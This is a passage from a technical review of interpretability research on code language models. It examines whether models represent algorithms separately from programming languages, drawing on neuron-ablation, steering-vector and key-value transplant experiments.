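| C++ | 4.39 | 4.63 | 364 |
| PHP | 4.36 | 4.84 | 881 |
| Kotlin | 5.02 | 6.08 | 1,055 |
| C | 5.01 | 6.51 | 605 |
| Java | 4.61 | 6.77 | 825 |
| Go | 4.81 | 6.83 | 921 |
| C# | 5.08 | 7.10 | 1,438 |
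| Rust | 6.97 | 8.09 | 1,705 |

No single programming language is the hub for the others. Six pivot languages fall between 4.36 and 4.81, and which one comes first depends on the model and on how far its states are compressed. Ruby came first with the states compressed to 96 dimensions or fewer, and Java came first in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained to follow instructions. Go, C# and Python, the three languages that earlier work had singled out, did moderately or poorly, ranking sixth, ninth and tenth.

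Ruby and Python led in the English-to-code direction at every level of compression. They also led in the instruction-trained model, although C++ almost tied with Python there. Diera and colleagues conclude that Python stands out for its closeness to English rather than for a central position among programming languages.

Ruby and Python may lead partly because their programs are short. Unlike the geometric comparisons, pivoted retrieval didn't use length-matched programs, because it needed the same 100 problems in every language. Ruby and Python have the shortest programs in the table, and C# and Rust have the longest. Across the 11 languages, the rank correlation between average length and the English-to-code ranking is about 0.73. Length can't be the whole explanation, because JavaScript does much better than its length would suggest, but the experiment doesn't show how much of Ruby's and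 Python's lead is due to length.

Pivoted retrieval from English also scored higher than direct retrieval, which compared descriptions and programs without any rotation. That doesn't show that going through Ruby helped, because only the pivoted version had been trained on matching pairs. The missing control is a rotation trained directly from English to Rust. If that scored as well, the gain couldn't be attributed to Ruby.

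The method also does not show what a model does when it runs. The researchers rotate states that the model has already computed, and the rotations never affect its output. Diera and colleagues make this point themselves and propose activation patching as the next step.

### What would make a language a causal pivot

The word "hub" has covered four different roles:

| Role | What would show it | Evidence so far |
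|---|---|---|
| Default | The model writes it when the prompt leaves the language open | Python in most models |
| Training partner | Training on it improves other languages | Python for most, C# for Java |
| Geometric centre | Its states lie nearest to those of all other languages | C# or Go by small margins, depending on the method |
| Causal pivot | Changing its representation changes translation between two other languages | No direct test |

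A language can have any of the first three roles without the fourth. For example, Go has few constructs of its own, so it may end up near the average of the other languages even if the model's processing of those languages doesn't pass through that average.

To test whether a model translates through C#, a researcher could have it translate Java into Rust while removing from its middle layers whatever distinguishes C# from other languages. If the model does go through C#, the Rust should get much worse than it does after an equally large edit to the part for a control language, such as PHP. The control language would have to be about as close to Java as C# is, because otherwise the Rust might get worse only because the edit damaged the model's reading of the Java. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) provides some evidence that a third language isn't always needed, since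 it reports direct switches between four languages inside Llama 3.1 8B.

Another test would check whether the model keeps information that the pivot language can't express. When Yun and colleagues used JavaScript as a written intermediate step, most of the failures came from mismatched types, because JavaScript code often doesn't state a value's type. Plain Python often doesn't either. A model that translated Java to C# through an internal Python version should therefore confuse `int` with `long`, unless its later layers got the types from the original Java. Blocking attention from those layers to the Java code would prevent this. If the model still got the types right, its middle layers must have held more information than ordinary Python can express.

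## Where in the network is the output language settled?

However much Rust and C# share in a model's middle layers, the model must eventually produce the syntax of only one. One way to find where the output language is settled is to look for neurons that respond to a single language. A neuron is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and applies a fixed function to that sum. The result, called its activation, determines how strongly the neuron affects the next hidden state.

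### Measuring a neuron's preference

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a measure called language activation probability entropy (LAPE) for human languages. They run text in each language $z$ through the model and record $p_z$, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing these rates by their sum gives proportions $q_z$, and the score is the entropy of the proportions:

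$$q_z = \frac{p_z}{\sum_{z'} p_{z'}}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_z q_z \ln q_z$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Java tokens and on 5% of the tokens in each of Python, Ruby and English. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives 0.80 for Java and 0.067 for each of the others, and the entropy of these proportions is 0.72. If the neuron were equally active in all four languages, the entropy would be 1.39.

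A neuron with a hundredth of those rates would also score 0.72, even though it would almost never be active. Tang and colleagues therefore require a high activation rate in at least one language, by default above the 95th percentile of all rates. Among the neurons that pass, they select those with the lowest scores, up to 1% of the network.

The selected neurons can still belong to several languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts a shared neuron as specific to each of its languages if its entropy is low enough. With many languages, LAPE can even rank a shared neuron as more specific than one that is mostly active in a single language. For example, with twelve languages, a neuron active on 60% of tokens in one language and 5% in the rest has an entropy of 1.84. A neuron active on 60% of tokens in both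 Java and C#, and 5% in the other ten, has a lower entropy of 1.77.

The score also depends on which languages the researcher includes, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes. If the neuron in the four-language example is also active on 60% of tokens in C, C++ and C#, adding those languages raises its score from 0.72 to 1.59. It looked like a Java neuron only because the comparison included no similar language.

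### Early, late and last layers

Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used up to 50,000 files in each of C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, and up to 50,000 English Wikipedia articles. The default settings selected about 400 neurons per language on average, so the researchers used that number for every language to make the results comparable.

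Both models have layers numbered 0 to 31. Most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a second group in layers 18 to 22. But neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, where Llama 3.1 had more of them than CodeLlama. These positions come from a run with 1,400 neurons per language, but other neuron counts gave a similar distribution.

Human languages show a similar pattern. In the 80-layer Llama-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert that representation back into words. In code, programming languages may share most of the early neurons because these neurons respond to tokens such as `while` or an opening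 brace, which look the same in many programming languages.

The neurons' positions suggest these roles but don't prove them. In an ordinary Rust file, the model reads Rust and predicts Rust at every token, so LAPE can't separate neurons that recognise the language from neurons that help write it. A better test would record activations when a model has read only Java and is about to write its first line of Rust.

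The exclusive neurons in the last three layers more likely supply the details of a language the model has already settled on than choose that language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, patching changed the choice between related human languages from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. Diera and colleagues could identify a program's language with a simple classifier at almost every layer of three code models, so information about the language is present long before the last layers.

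### Switching neurons off

Kargaran and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons matter by setting their activations to zero and measuring how much perplexity rose. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the neurons are specific to Rust, switching them off should raise perplexity on Rust much more than on other languages.

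In Llama 3.1, this worked for most languages, and the gap usually widened as the researchers switched off more neurons. It stayed small for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. The hidden states for C# and Java aligned best with those for the other languages in this model, so Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the neurons identified as specific to these two languages are largely shared. LAPE may also favor neurons shared by two languages, which would add to the problem.

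In CodeLlama, switching neurons off had little effect on any programming language. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons, about 3.5% of the total, sometimes damaged other languages more than the intended one. Only English had clearly separate neurons. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's extra training on code made its programming neurons highly shared, but they haven't tested this on other models. The choice of English text may also have contributed, because encyclopedia articles differ from source code in far more than language. Some of the "English" neurons may respond to ordinary prose and play no part when a model represents a loop with an English word.

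English is much harder to isolate from other human languages than from programming languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B with English and six other human languages, and found that switching off the English neurons did no measurable damage. A neuron that seems specific to English when English is compared with Rust may seem general when the comparison is with French.

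The paper also identifies a problem with LAPE's definition of "active". Llama's activation function allows small negative values, which still affect the next hidden state, but LAPE treats them as inactive. LAPE also misses a neuron that is always positive but much stronger in one language, because its activation rate is 100% in every language. A method that compares the full range of activations found English neurons that did matter, and about two-thirds of them had a negative average on English text. Nobody has reported the same comparison for programming languages, so the apparent lack of Java or C# neurons could be partly an artifact of LAPE.

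### Programs that no longer run

In a more practical test, Yin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write programs in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. The model had three attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed all its tests. Switching off the neurons LAPE had selected for a language barely affected results in that language and sometimes improved them. Switching off the Python neurons did more damage to JavaScript, where the share of problems solved fell from 40.9% to 26.0%.

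This doesn't necessarily contradict the perplexity results. A small loss of confidence at many tokens can raise perplexity without changing which tokens the model writes. The comparison also used five languages instead of twelve.

Yin and colleagues then developed their own measure, the programming language specialization (PLS) score. For a neuron with activation $a$ on a code sample $s$ and prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$, it is:

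$$\text{PLS}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in z}\left[\,|a(s)| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a(s)}\right|\,\right]$$

The derivative measures how much the loss changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero. A very active neuron therefore scores zero if the prediction doesn't depend on it. A neuron counts as language-specific if it scores at least 1.5 times higher in one language than in any other and is in the top 1% overall.

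The table gives the percentage of problems Llama-3.1-8B solved in each language after losing the neurons selected for that language. The last column gives the percentage after the model lost the same number of randomly chosen neurons as in the PLS column.

| Language | No neurons off | LAPE neurons off | PLS neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
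| Java | 49.4 | 51.5 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 46.3 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 34.8 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

The PLS neurons clearly matter. Go had only 315 of them, or 0.023% of the total. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose Go score fell from 71.3% to 4.3% and Python score from 76.8% to 43.9%. But a single syntax error makes a program fail every test, so a model could score close to zero while still representing the algorithm correctly.

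The number of neurons per language is less informative, because it depends on the cutoffs and on how strongly each language activates the network. Llama had 4,656 neurons for Python and 315 for Go, while Qwen had 6,110 for Go.

These experiments also offer a rough test of whether Python is a pivot. If a model worked out every program in Python first, losing its Python neurons should harm all the other languages. In Llama, it harmed them all, and more than losing random neurons did. JavaScript fell to 9.2%, compared with 37.2% after losing random neurons, and C++ fell to 29.3%, compared with 36.6%. In Qwen, losing the Python neurons did less damage than losing random ones in C++, Go and JavaScript, and about the same in Java. The Llama result could also reflect syntax or habits that Python and JavaScript share. The Qwen result is weak evidence against a pivot, because the 1.5 cutoff excludes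 any neuron that matters equally to Python and to the languages that supposedly pass through it.

Yin and colleagues used the same neurons to decide which parts of Llama to train further. Training on Python raised Llama's Python score from 36% to 46%, compared with 42% for LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights. All the reported scores are multiples of 2%, so each language was probably tested on 50 problems, and the advantage over LoRA is probably two more problems solved. Averaged over the five training languages, scores for the languages not being trained fell by 2.6%, compared with 7.0% for LoRA.

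### Concept layers

To locate what the languages share, Yin and colleagues compared hidden states for the same function in different languages. They also compared each function with a copy that had random strings for variable names. Both similarities were at or near their highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen's 64.

Yin and colleagues then trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict a token's role in the program's syntax tree, such as part of a loop or of an arithmetic operation. Its accuracy was highest in the early layers, fell to a minimum at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again toward the output. They call the ranges where similarity is high and the classifier predicts syntax poorly "concept layers".

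The rise at the end differs from an earlier account. In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) found neurons for keywords in the lower layers and for broader topics, such as image processing, in the higher ones. They studied each programming language separately, so their method couldn't show whether languages shared a neuron.

Yin and colleagues didn't correct these similarities for anisotropy or rename the variables when comparing languages. But Diera and colleagues, who did correct for anisotropy, also found that solutions to the same problem stood out most from the middle layers onward. A classifier for problem type performed best at about the same depth in their two code generators.

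Another experiment by Yin and colleagues is less vulnerable to anisotropy. They used the similarity of two programs' hidden states to decide whether the programs do the same thing, which works only if unrelated programs have less similar hidden states. They scored the decisions by F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. Llama did best at layer 9, with an F1 of 0.823, compared with 0.684 when the researchers asked the model directly. Qwen reached about 0.86 at layer 38, compared with 0.768 when asked directly.

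Diera and colleagues' classifier shows that the language is still present even in these layers. The states seem to hold both what a program does and its language, as the sum that Christensen and colleagues proposed would predict.

### Shared by what?

The layered picture is consistent with a concept space and an algorithm not tied to any language, but it is almost as consistent with translation through a pivot language. If a model translated Java, Rust and C# into English in its middle layers, the neurons for those English words would be active for all three languages, as would neurons for a language-neutral representation if the model used one instead. Yin and colleagues found about 12,000 neurons in Llama that mattered in every language, and switching them off reduced the scores for all five languages to zero. The languages therefore depend on shared neurons, but those neurons could represent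 English words, abstract operations or something as basic as position.

The clear separation of English in CodeLlama doesn't rule out an English pivot either. If the model used English neurons whenever it wrote code, LAPE would not select them as specific to English, because they would also be active on code. The same reasoning could explain why Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in Llama-2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. They suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own, but the model may also be using English neurons for the other languages.

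Neurons active on every programming language but not on English prose would be more informative. LAPE misses them because it selects neurons with low scores, and a neuron active on 60% of tokens in eleven programming languages and 5% in English scores 2.42, close to the maximum of 2.48. Treating all code as one language would reveal them. If the model needed such neurons in its middle layers to write code, those layers could not be representing the program in English alone.

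The order of the layers gives weaker evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the concept layers end at about layer 15, roughly where English words and programming keywords start to become probable under the logit lens. Representations of programs in different languages are therefore already similar before the lens shows much English. The lens is unreliable that early and could be missing English that is there. Still, the order fits somewhat better with a shared representation that comes to resemble English in later layers than with one built from English words.

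## Can the algorithm and the programming language be changed separately?

If a model represents what a program computes separately from the programming language, a researcher should be able to change either one inside the network without changing the other. One way to test this is to add something to the model's internal state and check whether the model then writes a different program that works. Switching neurons off can't test this, because it only breaks programs.

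### Changing only the language

Rahman and colleagues changed the default language of three code models by adding vectors to their hidden states. They built these vectors for five pairs. One pair was Python and C++, and the other four were pairs of libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. For each pair, they averaged the hidden states over the last few tokens of prompts that asked for one side, did the same for the other side, and took the difference. They added the resulting vector to every token at a single layer, which they chose by trying all the layers on half of the prompts.

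Vectors that opposed the prompt's instruction overrode it more reliably when they pointed toward common options, such as Python or NumPy, than toward rare ones, such as CuPy, a counterpart of NumPy for graphics processors. Making a vector longer increased its effect, but past a certain strength the output became repetitive or broke off.

Another language model labelled each output by its language or library, and the researchers didn't test whether the code worked. Broken Python, or Python that solved a different problem, would have counted as a success. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can change the language, but not that the algorithm stays the same.

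*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* comes closer, because the model has a program to preserve. The paper averages the layer-19 hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B over 100 solutions to LeetCode exercises in Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript. These states form a separate cluster for each language. The model then receives code in one language, with no request to translate it. Adding another language's average at layer 19 makes the model write the program in that language. This worked for all pairs of the four languages.

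OpenAI's o4 model graded the translations, but again nobody ran them. The paper compares its method with other ways of steering but not with a random vector of the same length. The method also adds the target language's average without subtracting the source language's, so the edit strengthens whatever all the LeetCode solutions have in common.

A direct switch from Java to C++ doesn't rule out a third language in between. Yin and colleagues found that programs in different languages look most alike in layers 8 to 15 of this model. If the Java program had passed through an internal Python version in those layers, an edit at layer 19 would come too late to reveal it.

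### A correction that works in two languages

Some knowledge about programs applies in more than one language. Python and TypeScript, for example, both let programmers state the type of a variable or leave it out. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, had the code model StarCoderBase 1B fill in missing types in files from GitHub. They began with cases the model got right, then changed names or deleted other type annotations, without affecting what the program did, until the model made a mistake. In one file, the model correctly gave `config` the type `dict`, Python's name for a lookup table. After they renamed `config` to `__tmp0`, it predicted `Repository`, a type it had made up.

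For each kind of change, they subtracted the hidden state after the change from the hidden state before it, and averaged the differences over roughly 700 to 2,000 pairs. They added this average vector to layers 10 to 14 while the model worked on other files. The table shows the percentage of errors this corrected.

| Cause of the error | Python files: Python vector | Python files: TypeScript vector | Python files: random vector | TypeScript files: TypeScript vector | TypeScript files: Python vector | TypeScript files: random vector |
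|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Deleted annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Renamed variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| All changes combined | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

For renamed types, a vector from one language works almost as well in the other. The vector can't work just by raising the score of a particular answer, because the type for text is `str` in Python and `string` in TypeScript. For renamed variables, the evidence that vectors transfer is weak. The Python vector corrected fewer TypeScript errors than a random vector did, and even TypeScript's own vector corrected only slightly more than the random one.

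The published version, Lucchetti and Guha (2025), covers five models. With all the changes combined, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the TypeScript errors. The paper concludes that the models use the same mechanism to predict types in both languages. But every pair contrasts code as people wrote it with code containing odd names like `Type0`, so the vector may partly make the model treat a strange file as an ordinary one. That would help in both languages even if the model handled types separately in each.

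### A task the model can no longer read

Christensen and colleagues tried to change the algorithm and the language independently, and ran the resulting programs. They first needed a place in the network that holds the whole task. Each prompt began with a description, such as a request for a Rust function that returns the sum of a number's digits, and ended with a suffix, a formatting instruction that was the same in every prompt.

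As a transformer reads a prompt, each layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value. The keys determine how much later tokens attend to each earlier token, and the values are the information that attention retrieves. After the model had read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked attention to the description. The model could then get the task only from the keys and values at the suffix, whose words don't mention it.

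The screening covered 26 models trained to follow instructions, each tested on 31 tasks in ten programming languages, or 310 problems in total. The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as summing a number's digits, to harder ones, such as counting the numbers up to $n$ whose digits first rise and then fall. Three tasks used invented algorithms with made-up names, which the models could not have memorised. A program passed if it gave the right answer for six inputs.

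The best coding models still solved many of the problems after losing access to the description, while weaker models generally lost more of their performance. Christensen and colleagues compare this to compiling, because the model has turned the description into an internal form it can work from. That form has limited capacity. When they gave Gemma 4 31B extra instructions on details such as variable names and comments, it needed a longer suffix to store them all.

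The main experiments used the top three models from the screen: Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen3.6 27B. They also included RWKV-7 13B, a recurrent network that carries information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Pythia 6.9B, an older model trained on little code, served as a control.

### From a digit sum to a digit product

The additive model described at the start predicts that the difference between two functions is the same in every language. To turn a digit sum in Rust into a digit product, the researchers therefore measure the difference in languages other than Rust. Let $\bar{Z}(f, \lambda)$ be the average of the stored keys and values at the suffix over prompts for function $f$ in language $\lambda$. The edit is:

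$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\left[\bar{Z}(\text{product}, \lambda) - \bar{Z}(\text{sum}, \lambda)\right]$$

The set $\Lambda$ contains the donor languages, and $|\Lambda|$ is their number. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt that asks for a digit sum in Rust.
2. The researchers block attention to the words that name the function.
3. They add $\Delta$ to the keys and values at the suffix.
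4. The model writes a program, always choosing the most probable token.
5. The researchers run the program on six inputs. It passes if it is in Rust and returns the product of the digits each time.

For the input 234, the original program would return 9 and the new one should return 24. Replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign isn't enough, because a running product has to start at 1. If it started at 0, as a running sum does, the result would always be 0.

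Suppose a state has only two numbers, the first for the function and the second for the language. The digit sum is (1, 3) in Java and (1, 5) in Go, and the digit product is (4, 3) in Java and (4, 5) in Go. The difference between product and sum is (3, 0) in both languages. Adding it to the Rust sum, (1, 7), gives (4, 7), which should be the Rust product. If the Go product were (4, 6) instead, the average difference would be (3, 0.5) and the edited Rust state would be (4, 7.5). The model might still write the right program from that state, so a successful edit shows only that adding a function part and a language part approximates the state well enough.

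### Transport, installation and composition

Christensen and colleagues call this first test transport, because it replaces one function with another. In installation, the prompt names a language but no function, and the researchers add the function. In composition, the prompt names neither, so they add one edit for the function and another for the language. To get a digit product in Haskell, for example, they take the function edit from prompts that never mention Haskell and the language edit from prompts that never mention digit products. Composition is the most demanding of these tests, because no donor prompt includes both the function and the language.

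Each test had 36 trials, covering four functions in nine languages. In Qwen, RWKV and both Gemma models, the edits generally produced the intended program. Edits measured in other languages had most of the effect of edits measured in the language the model was writing. Changing the function and the language together also worked well. Adding a third edit to set the strategy (loop or recursion) made success much less likely.

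The same edits had no useful effect in Pythia, so the procedure doesn't work on every language model. But Pythia writes code so poorly that the edits might have failed however it represented functions and languages. The failure in Mistral Small 3.2 is more informative because that model can write code. When Mistral still had access to the description, its programs matched the description rather than the edit. When the description was blocked, it produced far fewer working programs. Mistral may store the task somewhere other than the suffix, or it may not separate function from language in this way.

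The models that passed were chosen because they keep the task at the suffix. The four functions were also selected: the digit sum, the digit product, the sum of the squared digits and the number of even digits. The models could already solve all four with the description blocked, and each function needs only one pass over the digits. The experiments don't test whether the algorithm can be separated from the programming language as neatly for a graph search or a database query.

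The researchers never used Python as the target language, because every tested model defaults to it. If they had, a model could have passed by writing Python even when the language edit had no effect. Excluding Python makes the success rates more credible, but it also means that they didn't test edits toward the language most often proposed as an internal pivot.

The donor prompts also described each function in the same words as the edited prompt. When the researchers used wordings that were not in the donor prompts, most edits still worked, though a smaller share than with identical wording.

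In a harder experiment, the researchers estimated a modification, such as squaring the result, from several functions and applied it to a function that was not among them. The donor prompts also differed from the target prompt in language and wording. The edit produced a correct program in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV, 88 in Qwen, 71 in the smaller Gemma and 48 in the larger one. Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never produced one. In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program contained a visible but incorrect attempt at the modification. An edit can evidently transfer "square the result" to a new function and language, but in the larger Gemma it usually doesn't produce a correct program.

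### A program in place of a description

All these tests gave the model an English description of what to compute, so the edit from sum to product could carry little more than the English word "product". Christensen and colleagues also ran a version that gave the model a program with no description of what it did. They stored the state at the suffix, placed it in a prompt that contained no program, and only then named the language to write in.

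In each model, between 93% and 100% of these transplants produced a correct program, and random edits produced none. The percentages count only programs that the model could already reproduce from the suffix alone. For one algorithm, Qwen could do this for only 13 of 90 language combinations.

In the transformers, the transplanted state is not a copy of the program's text. When Gemma 4 31B could see the program and had to write it in the same language, it copied the program exactly in 39 of 40 cases. Working from a transplanted state, it wrote 32 correct programs, none identical to the original. RWKV, however, reproduced 35 of 40 programs exactly, so its memory had kept their wording as well as what they did.

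One of the algorithms, `kanex`, adds the digit count to the digit sum, so 352 gives 10 + 3 = 13. When the researchers transplanted the state from a single program into Gemma 4 31B, the model wrote `kanex` correctly in 42 of 50 cases. When they first averaged the states from several languages, the model failed in all ten cases, writing an ordinary digit sum without adding the digit count. The other three models wrote `kanex` from averaged states in nine or ten out of ten cases, so the failure isn't general. But it suggests that Gemma 4 31B doesn't represent the extra step the same way in every language.

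Edits from a single language can also bring some of that language's habits along. In one trial, the researchers took the strategy "use iteration" from a Haskell digit sum and applied it to a Java program in Gemma 4 31B. The model wrote valid Java, but with a helper function that calls itself and passes the running total along, a common style in Haskell. Asked in words for iteration in Java, it wrote a `while` loop. Christensen and colleagues account for this with a correction to the part of the sum that represents strategy:

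$$Z_S \approx Z_S(s) + \delta Z_S(s, \lambda)$$

The correction depends on both the strategy $s$ and the language $\lambda$, so strategy and language are not fully separate. Some dependence is unsurprising, because the natural way to write a loop differs between Haskell and Java.

### An artificial set of languages

To find out what kind of training data leads to separate representations, the researchers trained small transformers to predict the next token in artificial sequences, using no other data. Three "functions" generate sequences of symbols by different rules, and eight "languages" determine which tokens stand for the symbols. In one function, for instance, every third symbol is usually the remainder when the sum of the previous two is divided by 3.

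One version of the model let each layer attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while the other let every layer attend to the whole sequence. Both predicted almost as well as is mathematically possible, but composition succeeded in 99% of trials in the first model and 9% in the second. When the researchers blocked the second model's access to the prompt, it scored 8% even if the prompt had specified the right function and language. This model could normally look back at the prompt, so it didn't have to pass the task along. This may be why Mistral failed, and it fits the finding that the best models in the screen were recurrent or combined full attention with local or linear attention.

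Christensen and colleagues argue that sharing a mechanism across languages also saves space. Suppose the mechanism needs 10 dimensions and each of 20 languages needs 5 of its own. The total is 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 dimensions if the mechanism is stored once, and 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 if it is stored separately for each language.

All eight artificial languages were equally common, so a shared representation doesn't require a dominant language. But the representation may have depended on a shared vocabulary. For each symbol, a language used a token shared by all eight languages 80% of the time and its own token the other 20%. The model could have converted each language's own tokens into the shared ones, much as a code model might convert everything into familiar keywords. Repeating the experiment with fewer shared tokens would show how much they matter.

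### Learning an algorithm in Python only

If languages share a representation, teaching a model a new algorithm in one language should help it write that algorithm in others. The researchers trained several models on nine Python examples of a single algorithm, combining three wordings of the request with three implementations. One of the four algorithms tested, `vantril`, counts the distinct digits in a number. After this training, the capable models could write each algorithm in more than one language besides Python, though not in all nine. Pythia learned the Python version but couldn't write the algorithm in any other language.

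This result supports a shared representation, but translation through Python would predict it too, because the training used only Python. Training only on OCaml would be a useful comparison. If the models translate through Python, an algorithm learned in OCaml should be harder to carry over to other languages than one learned in Python.

### Programs the agent has not written yet

The models in these experiments wrote functions of a few lines in one go, whereas a coding agent may revise a large program over dozens of steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded hidden states from 22,714 coding-agent runs by two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. They trained linear classifiers to predict from a hidden state whether the current program passes its tests.

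They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen passing case a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best classifier for Qwen reached 0.83, and the middle layers were the most informative. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether the program would pass at a later step. On two sets of tasks, the AUC for Laguna was 0.77 and 0.82 for the current program, and about 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later.

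Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents edits it has yet to make. But a program's label stays the same until the next edit. The typical run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program 25 steps later will often be the one the agent already has. The classifier could also beat chance by recognising hard tasks, which the agent is likely to fail at any step. Testing only cases where a new edit changes the outcome would remove both advantages.

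Even a clear result of that kind would be little evidence about which language the representation is in, because a program in any language can pass or fail the tests. The study also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so it doesn't test whether the agent uses the information.

### An English or Python part inside the edit

The edits by Christensen and colleagues are the strongest evidence that a model can represent the algorithm separately from the output language. They make it unlikely that the tested models store an unrelated version of each simple function for every language, but they don't show that the shared part is neutral between languages.

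Suppose a model worked out every program in Python first and stored a separate instruction about the language to write. With $P(f)$ for the Python version of function $f$, its state would be:

$$Z(f, \lambda) = Z_0 + P(f) + Z_L(\lambda)$$

The difference between a digit product and a digit sum would then be $P(\text{product}) - P(\text{sum})$ in every output language. An edit estimated from Java and Go would work in Rust, and transport, installation and composition would all succeed. Leaving Python out of the donor languages would not change these results, because the states for Java and Go would also contain $P(f)$. The same holds if $P(f)$ is an English description of the function. Averaging over languages would preserve $P(f)$ because all of them share it, as it could have preserved an English word in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues.

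The model could plausibly be using some English internally, because the `range` experiment showed that a direction built from English words can change Python code. Showing the model a program instead of a description removes the English request from the prompt, but the model could still summarise the program in English internally. The Haskell-style Java is slight evidence against the idea that the model always translates through Python. If the model had first translated the Haskell program into ordinary Python, it would probably have lost the self-calling helper function, since Python programmers would normally write a loop.

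The logit lens can't read these edits directly, because they consist of keys and values rather than hidden states. A researcher could instead measure how the keys and values change when the model reads about sums and products in English prose, and remove that direction from the edit. If the edit still turned a Rust sum into a Rust product, the model would not need that English component. The same test is harder for Python, because Python code shares so much with code in other languages. Integer types would work better here, and they could also expose a Python pivot in translation. If an edit estimated from Java and C++ changed the result of a Rust function from a 32-bit to a 64-bit integer, the shared state would have to contain more than an ordinary Python program.
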